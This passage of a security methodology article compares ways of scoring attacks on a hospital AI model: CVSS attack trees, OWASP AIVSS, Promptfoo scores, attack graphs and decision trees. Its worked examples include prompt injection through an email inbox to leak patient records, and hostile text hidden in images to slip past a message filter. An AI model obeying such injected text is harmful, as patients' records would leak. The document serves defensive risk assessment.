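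The two methods rank the attacks differently by difficulty, even though the same authors rated the same assistant. In the CVSS tree, intercepting a web session is harder than manipulating the orchestrator or tampering with the model. The companion study gives interception a likelihood of 3 and the other two attacks 2 to 3, partly because those two require knowledge of clinical workflows or access to the model's internals. Neither study has attack data that could show which ranking is right.

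The likelihood scale also mixes how easy an attack is with how likely someone is to attempt it. A rating of 1 is for attacks that need insider access or rare conditions, yet Nagaraja and Bahsi raise session attacks from 3 to 4 if the attacker is an insider. An insider may find the attack easier, but few attackers are insiders, and a single rating can't show both.

### OWASP's AIVSS

Huang (2026) announced AIVSS version 0.8 in the press release *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dated 19 March 2026. The security company Spektion still listed 0.8 as the current version in mid-2026.

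The analyst rates ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They include acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, long-term memory and the ability to modify itself. The formulas are:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

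In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public relations agent consults. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 and the agent's ratings add up to 7.5:

Uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1.00 = 8.86, or 8.9

If a person had to approve every action, the autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0 and the score would fall to 8.4. Removing a capability therefore lowers this score somewhat, but it doesn't lower the CVSS path score. OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent, rather than just patch the flaw, when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score.

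AIVSS narrows the differences between flaws' CVSS scores. In OWASP's worked examples for the first eight of its ten core risks, the CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the final AIVSS scores range only from 8.9 to 10.0. Seven of the eight are Critical, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same severity band as equal. If a hospital rated its assistant once and used the same multipliers for every flaw, AIVSS would rank the flaws in the same order as CVSS. With ratings that add up to 7.5 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, the difference between any two flaws' scores would be about 27% of the difference in CVSS.

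The order can change if the analyst rates the ten properties separately for each flaw, as OWASP does. That adds ten judgements per flaw, some of which overlap with CVSS. In the tool misuse example, the agent's links to development systems raise both the CVSS impact and the rating for interaction with other agents.

OWASP says the 0.67 for strong mitigations was chosen by consensus and is provisional until there is data from real deployments. It limits the score of any strongly mitigated flaw to 6.7, which is Medium. AIVSS also requires CVSS 4.0, so a team can't use Nagaraja and Bahsi's path scores as inputs.

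### Promptfoo's score

Promptfoo adds up four components:

- Impact is worth 1 to 4 points, depending on the type of vulnerability.
- Exploitability is 0 if no attempt succeeds, and otherwise 1.5 + 2.5 × the success rate.
- The human factor is up to 1.5 points for attacks that a person can carry out by hand, multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2 × the success rate.
- Easy attacks get a further 0.1 + 0.4 × the success rate.

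In the documented example, an easy attack with critical impact works in 2 of 10 attempts:

4.0 + 2.0 + 1.26 + 0.18 = 7.44, or High

If at least one attempt has worked, the total score for an attack of this type is 6.8 + 3.2 × the success rate. An attack that works 2.3% of the time scores 6.9, and one that works 94.3% of the time scores 9.8. The score can therefore differ between two models that have the same CVSS vector.

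Small tests make it unstable, though. Under the published formulas, no successes in ten attempts would give a score of 5.3, and one success would give 7.1. If the attempts are independent, an attack with a true success rate of 20% has an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 51%, which corresponds to scores from 7.0 to 8.4, so the second decimal in 7.44 has no practical meaning.

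Promptfoo scores the whole system by taking the highest score and adding 0.25 for each additional High finding and 0.5 for each additional Critical one. A tester who reports five variants of one High problem as separate findings therefore raises the system's score by a full point. This could block a release, because Promptfoo suggests stopping deployment above a threshold such as 7.0.

### Attack graphs and decisions

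ATAG builds on MulVAL, an older tool that derives attack paths by logic. According to *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026), MulVAL converts the output of vulnerability scanners into logical statements. Gandhi and colleagues added facts and rules for AI agents, and began a database of language-model vulnerabilities. The made-up example below shows the principle in plain words:

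```
Facts
  Anyone can send email to the assistant's inbox.
  The assistant reads the inbox.
  The assistant can open patient records.
  The assistant can send email.

Rules
  If an attacker can write to a source that the assistant
  reads, the attacker can put text in its prompt.

  If an attacker can put text in its prompt, and the assistant
  can open records and send email, records can leak.

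Result
  outsider -> inbox -> prompt -> patient record -> outgoing email
```

This graph contains the route that Nagaraja and Bahsi placed behind a compromised user account in their tree. If the hospital turns off outgoing email, an analyst deletes one fact and the path disappears. But the tool can't find a path if a necessary fact or rule is missing. Gandhi and colleagues generated graphs for two multi-agent applications, including attacks that combined prompt injection with excessive permissions. These graphs are evidence that the tool can represent such attacks, but they don't show whether the attacks would succeed.

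Nagaraja and Bahsi object that attack graphs rely on details such as known vulnerabilities and network access rules, which a team often lacks until late in development. The team might be able to draw a rough graph from a list of planned connections, but its paths would be only as reliable as the plan.

SSVC starts from the action a team has to choose. OWASP's project is drafting an SSVC approach for AI agents to use together with AIVSS. A hospital's decision tree for prompt injection could look like this, although the questions and actions here are invented and not part of an official SSVC tree:

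```
Can an outsider get text into the assistant's prompt?
  No  -> review when the design changes
  Yes -> Can the assistant act or send data without approval?
           No  -> fix in the next release
           Yes -> Has it withstood an adaptive test?
                    Yes     -> launch, and repeat the test
                    No      -> do not launch
                    Not yet -> do not launch
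```

With a tree like this, nobody has to decide whether one point of exploitability equals one point of impact. The hospital states openly that an untested assistant counts as unsafe. The hospital's judgement is now in the questions and their order, and a badly chosen question can do as much harm as a badly chosen weight. For example, an assistant that can't act gets a lower priority here even if its wrong advice could kill a patient.

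### A data-access tree with measured rates

The three branches of Nagaraja and Bahsi's tree for leaking health records all score 7.5. The tree below simplifies each branch to one precondition (P) and one execution step (V), and replaces the scores with success rates.

Suppose the hospital has a test copy of the assistant with made-up patient records. In each trial, one tester has one working day to complete one step. For an execution step, the hospital gives the tester the foothold first, so the rate is conditional on the precondition. **All the counts are invented for illustration.**

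| Path | Step | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | P: get hostile text past the check on incoming messages | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |
| | V: make the model return another patient's record | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |
| Session takeover | P: get past the login | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |
| | V: take over a session and read a record | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Training data extraction | P: query the model without limits | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
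| | V: extract a record | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–16% |

The intervals show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. They use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. For a measured rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, the two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The conditional rates matter because testers who had to start session takeover without a foothold would succeed only about 16% of the time. That figure already includes the 20% for the login, so multiplying the two would count the login twice and give 3%.

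The hospital multiplies the rates along each path, then takes the highest result at the OR node. To carry the uncertainty through, it multiplies the low ends of the intervals together and the high ends together:

```
GOAL: leak a health record   [OR]      16%   (5-38%)

   Prompt injection       50% × 20% =  10%   (2-29%)
   Session takeover       20% × 80% =  16%   (5-38%)
   Training data          90% ×  0% =   0%   (0-16%)
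```

Session takeover has the highest rate, but its range overlaps heavily with prompt injection's. These ranges are wider than they need to be, because two rates will seldom both be at the same end of their intervals. Training data extraction failed in all 20 attempts, but that result is still consistent with a path success rate of up to 16%.

The 16% is the chance that one attacker succeeds with this much time and skill, not the hospital's yearly risk of losing a record.

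**If two steps share a cause**, multiplying their rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose the testers wrote 20 hostile texts for the prompt-injection path. Ten got past the message check, and the model obeyed four when the hospital placed all 20 directly in the prompt. If the two results are unrelated, about two of the 20 texts would both pass the check and be obeyed, which is the 10% in the tree.

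But if the four effective texts were hidden in images, which the check can't read, all four would get through and the path's success rate would be 20%. Prompt injection would then rank above session takeover, and the hospital would have a reason to work on the message check before the login. If instead only mild texts passed the check and the model ignored them all, the success rate would be zero.

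The hospital can measure the conditional rate by testing the execution step with only the ten texts that passed the check. If the model follows four of them, that rate is 40%, and the combined rate for the two steps is 50% × 40% = 20%.

A shared cause also matters when an attacker can try more than one path. An attacker who tries both prompt injection and session takeover has a 24% chance of success if the two are independent. If prompt injection works only where session takeover also works, the chance stays at 16%, the same as for session takeover alone.

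**To choose the next test**, the hospital can move one rate at a time across its interval, keep the others at their measured values, and see how much the result at the goal changes:

| Step | Result at the goal | Can the best path change? |
|---|---|---|
| Get text past the message check | 16% | No |
| Make the model return a record | 16–21% | Yes |
| Get past the login | 10–33% | Yes |
| Take over a session | 12–18% | No |
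| Query the model without limits | 16% | No |
| Extract a record | 16% | No |

A sensible team would first rerun the ten texts that passed the message check, because that would take far less time than testing the login further and could also change which path is best. The login is still the most valuable step to test. If 60 more trials left its rate at 20%, its interval would narrow to 13–30% and the result at the goal to 10–24%.

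### The case for the CVSS tree

The measured tree requires a running copy of the assistant and 120 days of testers' work for only six steps. Nagaraja and Bahsi's method requires neither, so a team can use it while it is still easy to change which sources the assistant reads or which tools it can call.

Security teams already know the CVSS vocabulary. An engineer who has never worked on language models can understand what it means for an attack to need no account and no user action. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that security, software and machine-learning teams often work separately and lack a common language for threats. An attack tree that shows a stolen session next to a poisoned training set gives these teams something specific to discuss.

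The method also makes its assumptions visible. Because Nagaraja and Bahsi list a CVE for each step, a reader can see that they used a flaw in a remote-access gateway to represent malware on a clinician's computer. Anyone who disagrees with that choice can change the vector and recalculate the path in a few minutes. A likelihood rating of 4 with a one-sentence explanation is harder to check.

A team can use the two kinds of tree one after the other. The design team scores the steps with CVSS, uses the tree to plan its tests, and switches to success rates when the assistant is running. It shouldn't mix CVSS scores and success rates in one calculation.

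### The record to keep with a score

A path score is hard to interpret without the information behind it. OWASP makes it optional to record the inputs to an AIVSS score, but two identical results can come from very different inputs. For a CVSS path score, a team should keep at least the following, shown here with invented entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tree | Version 3 of the diagram, the rules for combining scores, and the attacks left out, such as those through other hospital software |
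| Vectors and reasons | Stolen API key: AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, because a key in public code can be used without an account |
| Scorer | The analyst's name, and the steps that a second analyst scored differently |
| Model version | The exact model, its settings, its filters and the tools it can call |
| Untested leaves | All steps except direct injection, which testers tried 20 times |
| Date | 1 October 2026, with a review due at the next change of model or tools |

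If the team has measured success rates, it should also record the number of trials, what counted as a success, and how much time and information the testers had.
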